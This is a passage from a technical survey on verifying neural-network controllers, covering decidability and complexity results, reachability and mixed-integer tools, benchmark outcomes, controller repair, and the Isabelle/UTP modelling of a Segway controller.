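σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x,

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive a and b. From these, Isac and colleagues built the function exp(1/(1 + x²)), and Macintyre and Wilkie had already shown that an algorithm for statements with this function would solve Tarski's problem.

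The term ln(1 + x) comes from a rarely used activation function called NLReLU. The equivalence with Tarski's problem therefore holds for networks that may contain NLReLU as well as sigmoid, tanh and ReLU neurons. If Tarski's problem turned out to be undecidable, the question for networks with only sigmoid and tanh would still be open.

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) shows that verification of sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture from number theory limits which polynomial equations exponentials can satisfy. The paper also proves decidability without the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer, provided that certain exponentials are rational, including e raised to the power of each hidden bias. Although the paper describes its assumptions as mild, a network taken exactly as stored meets this condition only if all its hidden biases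 are 0. Computers store biases as rational numbers, and e raised to any rational power other than 0 is irrational.

An algorithm can compute eˣ to any number of digits, and enough digits will show which of two different numbers is larger. But if the numbers are equal, comparing digits can never confirm it. In practice, allowing a small tolerance avoids this difficulty. A problem is δ-decidable if an algorithm can always solve it with any given positive rational tolerance δ. The algorithm returns either "unreachable", which is exactly true, or "reachable within δ", which means that loosening every condition by δ makes the target reachable.

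Suppose we ask whether σ(x) can be at least 0.9 for some x from 0 to 2. The true maximum is σ(2), about 0.881. With δ = 0.001, the loosened target is still out of reach, so the algorithm must return "unreachable". With δ = 0.05, the algorithm may return either answer because both would be correct. If the target is a set of dangerous outputs, a loose tolerance can therefore cause a false alarm, but the algorithm will never return "unreachable" when a dangerous output is reachable. Ivanov and colleagues show that reachability is δ-decidable for sigmoid networks with any number of layers. Isac and colleagues cite a related result that the problem is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks when the tolerance applies only to the output.

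Real devices store numbers in finitely many bits, so trying every input would in principle settle any question about one pass through the network, but this does not make the worst case easier. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying quantised networks, whose values are short strings of bits, is PSPACE-hard when the requirement refers to those bits. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Those problems include all of NP and, most researchers believe, harder ones.

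### A limited number of steps

If the plant in a closed loop moves in discrete steps and its rule is piecewise linear, like the water tank's, then ten steps of the loop form one longer piecewise-linear function. An algorithm can chain together ten copies of the network and the plant and split on phases as before, even if there are infinitely many starting states.

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, worked out how much computation verification takes when the plant's next state is not fully determined. In one of their examples, an agent crosses a 3 × 3 grid of slippery ice. It picks a direction but may slip to the left or right of it, so each move has up to three possible results and the possible runs form a tree. They state requirements in bounded CTL, a temporal logic for such trees. A means "on every path",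 E means "on some path", and each operator is labelled with a number of steps. For example, AGᵏ safe means that every path stays safe for the first k steps.

Bounded safety claims like this one are coNP-complete, so deciding whether one can be violated is NP-complete, as it is for a single pass through the network. A violation consists of a starting state and a path of at most k steps from it to an unsafe state, so the algorithm needs only one copy of the system per step.

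Other claims are harder to decide. Suppose the claim is that from every starting state, the agent can reach its goal within ten steps on at least one path. A counterexample is a starting state from which every path misses the goal, and with three branches per step there may be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. The algorithm needs a separate copy of the system for each branch. Akintunde and colleagues show that all of bounded CTL is in coNEXPTIME, the class of problems whose counterexamples may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. They also show that it is PSPACE-hard, by translating logical formulas such as "for every X there is a Y such that…" into a loop that sets one variable per step. "For every" becomes an A in the requirement and "there is" becomes an E. The exact difficulty is somewhere between these two bounds.

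These results depend on the plant being piecewise linear. For plants with nonlinear differential equations, tools generally compute over-approximations instead.

### A computer program inside the loop

Without a limit on the number of steps, the reachability problem becomes undecidable. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove this using a plant that only returns the network's output as the next state, so the loop applies the network repeatedly.

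The proof uses two-counter machines. Each machine is a numbered list of instructions that work on two counters, c₀ and c₁, which hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (0 stays 0), or jump to another line if the counter is 0. The last line stops the program. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that no algorithm can determine, for every such program, whether it ever reaches its last line.

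At any moment, three numbers describe the program completely: the current line p and the two counters. Schilling and Zimmermann build a ReLU network that takes these three numbers and returns their values one instruction later. For each line ℓ, a few neurons compute a signal a that is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 for every other whole number. One suitable formula is

a = ReLU(1 − |p − ℓ|),

the same kind of narrow spike that escaped the grid earlier, except that here all the values that matter are whole numbers. Further neurons carry out the instruction on that line. The following formulas do this for c₀, and those for c₁ are analogous.

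| Instruction on line ℓ | New line | New c₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to c₀ | p + a | c₀ + a |
| Subtract 1 from c₀ | p + a | ReLU(c₀ − a) |
| Jump to line t if c₀ = 0 | p + a + (t − ℓ − 1) × ReLU(a − c₀) | c₀ |

In the jump instruction, ReLU(a − c₀) is 1 only if the program is on line ℓ and c₀ is 0. In that case the new line is ℓ + 1 + (t − ℓ − 1) = t. If c₀ is positive, the term is 0 and the program moves to the next line.

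When a is 0, all these formulas leave the numbers unchanged. The network can therefore compute every instruction side by side, and only the one on the current line changes anything. A ten-line program has nine instructions besides the stop. Eight of them return the old values and one returns the new values, so the network adds all nine results and subtracts the old values eight times.

In one three-line program, line 0 adds 1 to c₀, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if c₁ is 0, and line 2 stops. With states written as (p, c₀, c₁), the loop runs through (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on. c₁ stays 0, so the program never stops and the loop never reaches a state with p = 2.

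For any two-counter machine program, the loop reaches the last line exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could always decide whether the loop reaches its target could therefore decide whether any two-counter machine stops, which Minsky proved impossible. The network needs only three inputs, three outputs, integer weights and six hidden layers, and the loop has a single starting state. A second construction uses only one hidden layer by spreading each instruction over seven rounds of the loop, but its number of inputs grows with the program.

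The problem remains undecidable even when a system's values have a limited range, like a tank's level or a car's speed, rather than growing without limit as counters can. Akintunde and colleagues prove this by simulating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and storing its tape in the decimal digits of two numbers between 0 and 0.3. If the part of the tape to the right of the machine's head contains 1, 2, 1, the number is 0.121. Multiplying by 10 gives 1.21, from which the system reads the digit 1 and keeps 0.21. ReLU neurons are continuous, so they cannot round every number down. They can round these numbers down because the tape contains only the digits 0, 1 and 2, which leaves gaps between the possible values.

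The proof needs unlimited precision. A loop whose state has a limited range and a fixed number of digits has finitely many states, so an algorithm could in principle explore them all.

Undecidability means that every algorithm fails on some loops, but other loops can still be easy to verify. For example, four cells were enough to prove that the water tank never overflows. The undecidability proofs also give no reason to think that trained controllers resemble two-counter machines. They do rule out a fully automatic tool that settles every unlimited-time question about ReLU controllers, even when the plant is as simple as possible.

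### Real numbers as infinite words

Schilling and Zimmermann also have a positive result. If the loop has only one starting state, reachability is semi-decidable, because one can run the loop and wait for it to reach the target. One can't run the loop from every starting state if there are infinitely many, so they use Büchi automata, a standard tool in model checking. A Büchi automaton has finitely many states and reads an infinite sequence of symbols, called a word. It accepts the word if it can read it while visiting certain marked states infinitely often.

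A real number can be written in binary as an infinite word with a sign, so 2.5 is +10.1000…, with zeros continuing forever. To relate several numbers, one writes them underneath each other with the points aligned, and an automaton reads them column by column. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, so an automaton can check whether y = 2x by storing one digit at a time. For addition, it tracks the carry. For ReLU, it checks that the output equals the input if the input's sign is plus, and is 0 if the sign is minus.

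Marco Sälzer and colleagues showed that for every ReLU network there is a finite automaton that accepts exactly the words encoding an input and the network's output for that input. The automaton covers all real inputs without rounding.

Schilling and Zimmermann combine this automaton with a similar one for the plant to get an automaton for one step of the loop. Chaining k copies gives an automaton for k steps. They then restrict the first numbers to the starting states and the last to the target, and test whether the automaton still accepts any word, which an algorithm can always determine. They repeat this for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the loop can reach the target from at least one starting state, the procedure eventually detects this and stops; otherwise it runs forever.

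An automaton must be able to describe the plant. Suitable plants include those with several modes, each with its own linear rule and linear conditions for switching to another mode. Schilling and Zimmermann mention adaptive cruise control as an application. They set efficiency aside, so their method is not a practical tool. For linear plants, they note that polyhedra would work as well, because a ReLU network turns a polyhedron into finitely many polyhedra. But the automata show that real values alone do not rule out automata-based model checking. For ReLU networks with suitable plants, unlimited time makes the question undecidable.

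### What a theorem prover changes

Undecidability also limits theorem provers. Suppose every safe loop had a safety proof in Isabelle. A computer could then run any loop from its single starting state, checking for a violation, while it generated all possible Isabelle proofs, shortest first, and checked each one with the kernel. It would eventually find either a violation or a safety proof, and so decide whether the loop is safe. No algorithm can do this for every loop, so if Isabelle proves no false theorems, some safe loops have no safety proof in Isabelle. The same argument applies to Rocq, Lean and every other prover.

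A prover's user can supply an idea that an automatic search might not find. Often this is an inductive invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the three-line program above, the invariant "c₁ is 0 and the line is 0 or 1" shows that the program never reaches line 2. It holds at the start, line 0 leads to line 1, and line 1 leads back to line 0 because c₁ is 0. A tool that only computes the reachable states step by step would never finish, because c₀ keeps growing.

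Checking a proposed invariant is much easier than finding one. If linear conditions describe the invariant and the plant is piecewise linear, the main question is whether any state inside the invariant has a successor outside it. Answering this involves only one pass through the network and one step of the plant, so the question is decidable and no harder than the NP-complete problem from the beginning of this section. The invariant can come from a person, a language model or a model checker. For the tank, the model checker's four cells served as the invariant. An incorrect suggestion fails the check, so it only wastes time.

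Finding an invariant is not guaranteed. Some safe loops do not even have one that a finite list of linear conditions can describe. If they all did, a computer could decide whether any given loop is safe by running it while trying every such list in turn, but that problem is undecidable.

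## How far do symbolic model checkers get over the reals?

Splitting on the phases of the neurons can in principle settle any question about a piecewise-linear system over a limited number of steps, but the number of cases soon becomes too large. Practical tools therefore try to rule out most cases without checking each one.

### Turning a neuron into inequalities

One approach is to give the problem to a mixed-integer solver, a kind of program that businesses also use for scheduling and logistics. It takes a list of linear inequalities in which some variables are real and others must be whole numbers, and it searches for values that satisfy them all. A ReLU neuron is not linear, but one extra variable is enough to describe it. Let a be the neuron's weighted sum and z = ReLU(a) its output, and suppose that a always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The encoding adds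 a variable b, which must be 0 or 1, and requires

z ≥ 0,
z ≥ a,
z ≤ u × b,
z ≤ a − l × (1 − b).

If b is 1, the last line becomes z ≤ a, which together with z ≥ a gives z = a. Because z cannot be negative, neither can a, so the neuron is in its active phase. If b is 0, the third line forces z to be 0, and z ≥ a then means a is not positive, so the neuron is in its inactive phase. A whole network needs four such inequalities and one b per neuron, plus linear equations for the weighted sums. The encoding is exact, so every solution is a real input with its true output.

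The solver uses a method called branch and bound. It first lets each b take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this easier problem has no solution, there is no violation, and the solver finishes without trying any combination of phases. If it finds a solution with a fractional b, it splits the problem into one with b = 0 and another with b = 1, and continues with each.

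The amount of splitting depends on l and u. Suppose a neuron has a = 0, so its true output is 0. With l = −1 and u = 1, the relaxed problem allows outputs up to 0.5, at b = 0.5. With l = −100 and u = 100, it allows outputs up to 50. The solver has to rule out such false solutions by splitting. If the bounds show that a is never negative, the neuron is always active and doesn't need a b. Good tools therefore tighten the bounds before they start the solver.

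### What intervals lose

The quickest way to get bounds is to pass intervals through the network layer by layer. Consider

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for x from 0 to 2. The first neuron returns something in [0, 2] and the second something in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic puts y in [−1, 2]. The true range is [0, 1], because y equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. To reach −1, the first neuron would have to return 0 while the second returned 1, which would require x to be 0 and 2 at once.

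Splitting on the phase of the second neuron recovers the true range. If that neuron is inactive, then x ≤ 1 and y = x. If it is active, then y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The x cancels only because the tool keeps the formula for y. With plain intervals, cutting the range of x in half would still give [0, 2] for y on the upper half. The error shrinks only in proportion to the width of the pieces.

Many tools compromise by enclosing each undecided neuron between two straight lines. For x from 0 to 2, ReLU(x − 1) is never above x/2 and never below x − 1. So y is at least x − x/2, which is never negative, and at most x − (x − 1) = 1. These lines give the exact range without any splitting. The constant 0 is another valid lower line for the second neuron, but with it the upper bound on y is only 2. Some bounding methods therefore adjust the lines automatically to get the tightest bounds.

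### Errors that grow with time

In a closed loop, the tool feeds each over-approximation back in as the next input, so small losses of precision accumulate. Suppose the water tank from earlier, with its drain controlled by N(x) = ReLU(2x − 1), has a level between 0.7 and 0.8. N then returns a value between 0.4 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic combines the highest level with the weakest drain and the lowest level with the strongest, which puts the next level between 0.68 and 0.82. The true range is 0.72 to 0.78. Each step multiplies the width of the true range by 0.6 and the width of the computed range by 1.4. At the fifth step the computed range includes 1.019, a false overflow, although every actual run is by then within 0.004 of 0.75.

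The remedy is to record which drain value goes with which level. Write the level as 0.75 + 0.05α, where α can be anything from −1 to 1. Then N returns 0.5 + 0.1α, and the next level is

0.75 + 0.05α + 0.1 − 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.1α) = 0.75 + 0.03α,

which is exactly right. A set in this form, a centre plus several multiples of variables like α, is a zonotope. Zonotopes pass through linear steps without loss. An undecided neuron or a nonlinear plant adds a new error term, however, and when the terms become too many the tool merges some of them and enlarges the set.

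In more than one dimension, boxes also have a problem called the wrapping effect. If a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees per step, a square of states turns into a diamond, and the smallest upright square around the diamond has twice the area. After ten steps, the box has 1,024 times the area of the true set of states.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured such losses on a small rover with a ReLU controller and an inexact estimate of its own position. They computed the region from which the rover might hit an obstacle within a given time, once with the set-based tool NNV 2.0, which enclosed its sets in boxes at every step, and once by solving a differential equation on a grid. NNV's region was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a time limit of half a second, and 3.2 times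 for two and a half seconds. NNV also took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took less than half a minute on one graphics card. But the grid had 100 points for each of the rover's three state variables, and at that resolution a drone with twelve state variables would need 10²⁴ points.

### Unrolling the loop

Bounded model checking applies the exact encoding to a chain of k copies of the network and the plant, one for each step. The tool adds the starting conditions at one end and the violation at the other. The solver then either finds a bad run or proves that no run of k steps ends in a violation. Repeating this for k = 1, 2, 3, ... finds the shortest bad run first.

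In 2021, Akintunde and colleagues applied this to VerticalCAS, a system of nine neural networks that advises pilots to climb or descend. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. In the test, another aircraft is about 130 feet below, the pilot is descending towards it, and the two will meet horizontally in 25 seconds. The pilot follows each piece of advice with one of up to three accelerations. They checked whether the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds, for each k up to ten.

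With an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the answer was yes for all ten values, and no check took longer than half a second. At 22.5 feet per second, the tool found a run in which the distance falls to 97.7 feet after three seconds, although the system tells the pilot to climb every time. Some faster descents took much longer to check. At 39.5 to 40.5 feet per second, the ten-step checks took 22 to 29 minutes, and at 43.5 the tool reached its one-hour limit. Akintunde and colleagues suspect that these starting points are close to the border between safe and unsafe ones, where the bounds are looser.

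The experiment with the agent on slippery ice confirms how much the bounds matter. Proving that the agent avoids the holes for eight steps took 58 minutes with all the possible slips in one set of inequalities, but ten seconds with a separate problem for each path. The agent starts on a single known tile, so its position on each path is known exactly, while the combined problem has to cover every outcome at once. For the aircraft, the combined problem was usually faster because its bounds stayed tight and there were very many paths.

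### Claims about unlimited time

Unrolling can show that something bad happens within k steps, but it cannot prove that it never happens. No automatic method can prove this for every loop, because the unbounded problem is undecidable. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) combines unrolling with two other procedures that sometimes find such a proof. The controllers are recurrent networks, which keep some of their values as memory for the next step, so the system's state includes this memory. Requirements can be any formula of linear temporal logic whose basic statements are linear inequalities about the environment.

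| Procedure | "Always safe" | "Eventually reaches the goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | can refute | can prove |
| Lasso search | no use | can refute |
| Inductive invariants | can prove | can refute |

A lasso is a run that returns to a state it has already been in. If it has not reached the goal by then, it can repeat the same loop forever and never reach it. The lasso procedure, as published, contains an error. It computes the set of states that the system can be in after each number of steps without having reached the goal, and reports a lasso as soon as two of these sets overlap. But two different runs can pass through the same state at different times without either returning to it. For example, if a counter starts at 0 or 1 and goes up by 1 at each step, the run from 0 reaches 1 after one step, which is where the other run started. The procedure would therefore report that the counter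 may never reach 10, although it always does. The tool should require a single run to return to its own earlier state, which only takes an extra equation in the mixed-integer encoding.

To prove that something always holds, the tool looks for an inductive invariant in two ways. It can start with the initial states and keep adding the states that the system reaches next. If a step adds nothing new, the collected set is an invariant, and the tool only has to check that every state in it is safe. Or it can start with every state in the permitted range and compute where the system can be after one step, two steps and so on. If one of these sets contains only safe states, the system is safe from that step onwards, and unrolling checks the earlier steps. Hosseini and colleagues call the results minimal and maximal invariants. Both searches are automatic and may end with "unknown".

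The tool tries fast bounds first and turns to exact mixed-integer solving if they fail. The bounds are useful even then, as an example from the paper shows. A small recurrent network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can take any values from 0 to 1 at each step. It updates its memory z, initially 0, by

new z = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z).

Interval bounds allow z to rise by 1 at every step, so after three steps the bound is 3 and the tool cannot prove that z is at most 2. But the bounds also show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is always active and the search does not need to branch on it. This leaves two cases for the change in z before the outer ReLU, −2x₁ if x₂ is at least x₁ and −x₁ − x₂ otherwise. Neither is ever positive, so z stays at 0 forever.

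The main unlimited-time test was the cart-pole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The cart had to stay within 1 unit of the centre at all times, and the pole's angle could never exceed a limit, which was set at four values from 4.5 to 18 degrees. As printed, the formula restricts the angle on one side only. The tool proved the requirement at all four limits for a network with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons, taking 5 to 12 seconds each. It refuted the requirement at all four limits for a network with a single layer of 16 neurons, taking under three seconds each.

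For a network with one layer of 32 neurons, the tool proved the strictest angle limit in 41 seconds. The checks for two of the three looser limits timed out at 10,000 seconds, and the third ended after 7,571 seconds without an invariant. The proof of the strictest limit already covers the other three, since a pole that stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within 18. Evidently the difficulty depends on more than the number of neurons, and a looser requirement isn't always easier to check.

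The proofs are about an approximate cart, because Hosseini and colleagues replaced the sines and cosines in the environment's equations with piecewise-linear approximations. The three proofs that used a maximal invariant are also hard to reconcile with the published details. The cart's position ranges from −4.8 to 4.8, and the tool reports success after a single step, which would mean that a cart standing still at 4.8 is within 1 unit of the centre one step later. The computation may have used a narrower range than the published one. This doubt does not apply to the other two proofs, which used minimal invariants and therefore started from the initial states.

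Other claims took much longer. One test checked the "eventually" claim that a controller swings a pendulum up until it is nearly vertical. Each check took between 36 minutes and almost two hours for a network with 20 recurrent neurons, and three of the four checks ran out of time for a network with two layers of ten. Another test bounded a lander's angle after a fixed number of steps in a simulated moon landing with wind, using a controller with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. At ten steps this took 7 to 9 minutes, compared with 23 to 37 minutes for mixed-integer solving without the bounds. An older tool, which first rewrote the recurrent network as a much larger feed-forward one, ran out of time at six steps.

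### Following sets through the plant

Mixed-integer encodings need a plant with linear pieces, but most physical systems obey nonlinear differential equations. Engineers use reachability tools for these systems. At each control step, the tool takes the current set of states and computes a set containing every command the network might output. It then solves the differential equations for all these states and commands together until the next reading. It also has to cover the time between readings, because a collision can happen then.

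The tools differ mainly in the sets they use. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, in which variables like α can also be squared or multiplied together, so the sets can have curved edges. JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that contains the error. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models. NNV uses star sets, which are like zonotopes except that the α's must satisfy linear inequalities. POLAR approximates the network by polynomials. Verisig is designed for sigmoid networks. The sigmoid solves a simple differential equation, so Verisig can turn the network into part of the plant.

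The 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues report on had 12 benchmarks, which the organisers divided into 23 questions for CORA. CORA verified 14, refuted seven and left two open. All but four of the 23 took less than ten seconds. The table shows a selection, with the number of control steps calculated from each benchmark's time limit.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA's result | Seconds |
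|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 6 | 50 | verified | 3.2 |
| Drone reaching a set altitude | 12 | 50 | verified | 33 |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | refuted | 6.8 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | 95 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 30 | verified | 412 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 30 | verified | 2.3 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | verified from a smaller starting set | 227 |

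The car-following benchmark has six state variables, which would have produced over four trillion cells. CORA takes about three seconds on it because it follows one set of states from the given starting ranges, without covering the rest of the space.

How a controller is trained can greatly affect how fast CORA verifies it. The two robot controllers have the same task and the same size, two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster. For the first, it had to keep splitting the starting set into smaller pieces.

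The benchmarks also include VerticalCAS, which allows CORA to be compared with the mixed-integer method of Akintunde and colleagues. CORA assumed that the pilot chose either a middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together, so it did not cover every possible choice. With the latter, it verified an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second and found a violation at 22.5, in agreement with the mixed-integer results.

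Daggitt and colleagues write that such tools have finite horizons, "rarely exceeding a few hundred time steps". The competition supports this, since 11 of its 12 benchmarks cover only 10 to 50 control steps. The other, the cart-pole, covers 500, but CORA verified it only after shrinking the starting range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the starting set's original volume.

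The organisers chose these horizons, though, so they are not the limits of the tools. The number of steps is also a poor measure of difficulty. In the docking benchmark, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's set grew out of control within 40 steps. The spacecraft's starting position varies by 36 metres in each direction, while the drone's varies by less than one metre. A controller that steers all its runs towards the same point also keeps the sets small, so extra steps add little difficulty.

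### Controllers with finitely many values

Many small devices run their networks in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a set number of binary digits after the point. Such a quantised controller has finitely many inputs and outputs, and a proof about the real-valued network may not apply to it. For example, the tank's network N is safe with exact readings, but suppose the sensor rounds the level down to a multiple of 0.5 before passing it to N. At a level of 0.95, N receives 0.5 and keeps the drain shut, so the tank overflows at 1.05.

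With one more binary digit, the sensor rounds down to multiples of 0.25, and the tank is safe again. If the level is below 0.75, the drain stays shut and the next level is below 0.85. If the level is at least 0.75 but below 1, N receives 0.75 and opens the drain halfway, which exactly balances the inflow. If the tank is full, the level falls to 0.9. These three cases cover every real level, and none has any interval error because the controller's output is constant within each.

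A bit-precise checker reproduces the device's arithmetic exactly, including rounding and overflow. It translates every addition and multiplication into logic gates and uses a SAT solver to check whether any input leads to a violation. A "holds" verdict therefore applies to the numbers the device computes. But multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes a few hundred gates, so a network with 10,000 weights can require millions. The solver also cannot use the linear structure that makes real-valued ReLU networks manageable, and the worst case is no easier, as the PSPACE-hardness result for quantised networks shows.

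Another option is to train a controller that is a logic circuit from the start. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) uses circuits made mainly of small lookup tables, each storing an output for all 64 combinations of six bits. Ordinary gradient-based training works on them. Rounding the inputs divides the state space into box-shaped cells, and the controller has exactly one action for each cell. Julian and Kochenderfer needed a neural solver to find the controller's actions in a cell, but here the tool reads off the action, so only the plant's motion needs an over-approximation.

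### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, engineers usually retrain the controller, but this changes its behaviour everywhere and can create new faults. Blocking the action just before a crash is often too late, since a car may already be going too fast to stop. ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, uses the failed analysis to find where an earlier change would help.

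ReachECO computes the reachable boxes step by step until one of them leads to a possible violation, then tries other actions for that box. If none of them is safe, it goes back one step and looks for an action there that allows two safe steps in a row, then back another step for three, and so on. It records states from which a crash is unavoidable to avoid searching them again. Repairs for different failures can conflict because each cell can have only one action, so a constraint solver looks for an assignment of actions to cells that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. ReachECO then continues the analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

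In the first test, a car approaches another car that drives at constant speed, and the state consists of the distance between them and their relative speed. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers. In every case the reachable set stopped growing within 200 steps, which proves that the cars never collide, however long they drive. Like the cart-pole proofs, this is an exception to the rule that automatic tools give only bounded-time guarantees. The repairs took about 19 seconds per controller when ReachECO was given only the definition of a collision, and about 2 seconds when it was also given the states from which braking comes too late.

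With that extra knowledge, it changed the action in about 8% of the cells. Retraining the same controllers on failures that a verifier had found took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97%. Kresse and colleagues also tried fine-tuning ordinary ReLU controllers without the extra knowledge, but every resulting controller was unsafe in at least one simulation. The repairs raised the controllers' average training reward from 2,434 to 3,861, so they did not make the controllers worse at driving.

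Two further tests used plants from the competition with newly trained controllers. In the first, ReachECO certified three spacecraft docking controllers as safe until docking. For the controller with the most unsafe behaviour, it changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. In the second, a robot car had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Simulated runs almost never enter several of these cells, so the violation may have been a rare real fault or a product of over-approximation.

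Any controller that ReachECO returns is safe for the stated time, provided the sets contain all of the plant's motion. ReachECO can also return "unknown", for example when the over-approximation is too coarse for any repair to pass. Kresse and colleagues derived the formulas for the plant's motion separately for each benchmark, and all three plants have only a few state variables. They name systems with more state variables as the most important remaining problem.

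## How does Isabelle/UTP describe a neural controller, and what must be proved?

Reachability tools model a controller as a function from sensor readings to commands, computed at fixed intervals. In a real robot, that function is one component of a program that also reads sensors, switches between modes and passes messages. The York group set out to prove properties of the whole program. They take a conventional controller as the specification and prove that a network's outputs always stay within a stated distance of that controller's outputs.

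### From a diagram to a network

The method begins with a diagram in RoboChart, the group's language for modelling robot software. The outermost box, the module, contains one or more controllers and a description of the robot's hardware. This description lists the events the robot can send, such as a new angle reading, and the operations it offers, such as setting the speed of a motor. A conventional controller contains state machines, which consist of states and the transitions between them.

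In Attala's description of the Segway's module, a state machine called BalanceSTM runs the main cycle. In every cycle, it sends the angle error and the change in that error to the component AnglePID and waits for the result. In some cycles, it also queries two similar components for speed and rotation. It then sets the two motors. AnglePID has two states. In the first, it reads its inputs. In the second, it calculates P × error + D × change, sends the result and returns to the first state.

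Attala extended RoboChart with a kind of block that holds a trained network. The block that replaces AnglePID has the same two input events and the same output event, so the other components don't change. It contains the number of neurons in each layer, the activation function, and the weights and biases, which an engineer can type in or load from a file. Rules ensure that these are consistent. For example, every neuron must have one weight for each of its inputs.

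The thesis gives the trained values for the Segway. Let e be the error and d the change, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The hidden neuron computes

h = ReLU(1.22838e + 0.132874d + 0.125424),

and the output neuron computes ReLU(0.744636h − 0.107753). Since e and d are never negative, the hidden neuron is always active. The whole network therefore simplifies, with rounded numbers, to

N(e, d) = ReLU(0.9147e + 0.0989d − 0.0144).

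The controller outputs 0 in a small corner near e = d = 0 and elsewhere follows a linear formula much like the one it replaces, so it is about as simple as a trained controller can be.

### One process per neuron

RoboChart's conventional components already had a meaning as CSP processes, so Attala and colleagues defined the network as a CSP process too. Each neuron is a process made up of smaller ones. For each incoming connection, one process multiplies the value it receives by the connection's weight and passes the product to a collator. The collator adds up the products and the bias, applies ReLU and sends the result to the next layer.

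The channel layerRes carries the results. The event layerRes.2.1 carries the output of the first neuron in layer 2, and layer 0 stands for the network's inputs. The model uses CSP's hiding operator to hide all events except the inputs, the final outputs and a shutdown signal. The network starts again after sending its outputs, and keeps doing so until the rest of the software stops.

Modelling the network as CSP processes takes much more writing than the one-line function it represents. But it makes the network the same kind of object as the components around it, so CSP's rules for combining and comparing processes apply to it too. The group first tried the translation in FDR on a discretised network. For real numbers, they needed a notation with better support for data.

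*UTP, Circus, and Isabelle* (Woodcock, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) recounts the history of the Circus language. In 2000, Jim Woodcock visited Ana Cavalcanti in Brazil, where they and Augusto Sampaio formed a reading group on Hoare and He's book about Unifying Theories of Programming (UTP). They noticed that the book's version of CSP lets a process have program variables, and wondered what would happen if they described the data in Z, a specification language based on set theory. The result was Circus, which combines Z's treatment of data with CSP's treatment of communication.

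An early Circus case study, the control software for a steam boiler, shows why data is a problem for FDR. The software kept the detailed history of sensor messages in one process and made decisions in another, which received only a few abstract events, so FDR could check the second process automatically. A neural network cannot be split this way because nearly everything it does is arithmetic on its data.

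By 2025, Attala and colleagues had a tool that generated the Circus model from the diagram. They had also added a process to the model that scales each reading, passes it to the network and converts the answer back, because networks usually train on numbers in a common range such as 0 to 1. A scaling mistake like the water tank's forgotten division by 200 now changes the model's outputs and can make the proof fail.

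The tool writes the model in IsaCircus, a version of Circus for Isabelle. The channel that carries the change in the error has the type "real", and the activation function is max 0 x for a real number x. FDR would need a list of the values that the channel can carry, but a proof in Isabelle refers to the value as x and assumes only that x is a real number.

### Programs as predicates

In UTP, a program is a predicate, a formula that is true or false of a set of observations. Many observations come in pairs, with x for the value before the program runs and x′ for the value afterwards. The assignment x := x + 1 becomes the predicate

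x′ = x + 1.

A specification is a predicate too. If x only has to grow, the specification is x′ > x. The program meets it because x′ = x + 1 implies x′ > x for every x. In UTP, a program P refines a specification S, written S ⊑ P, if P implies S. Foster and colleagues point out that this makes refinement a question of logic, which a theorem prover can handle. Isabelle/UTP provides the definitions, the basic laws, and tactics that turn statements about programs into ordinary statements of higher-order logic.

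Some observations are not program variables. A model of time can include a variable called clock, with the rule clock ≤ clock′ to exclude programs that run backwards in time. UTP's theory of communicating processes has the following observations.

| Observation | What it records |
|---|---|
| tt | the trace: the events since the process started, in order |
| ref′ | the refusals: the events that the process cannot take part in next |
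| st, st′ | the values of the program variables before and after |
| ok, ok′ | whether the process is in a stable condition before and after |
| wait, wait′ | whether the process is waiting for another process |

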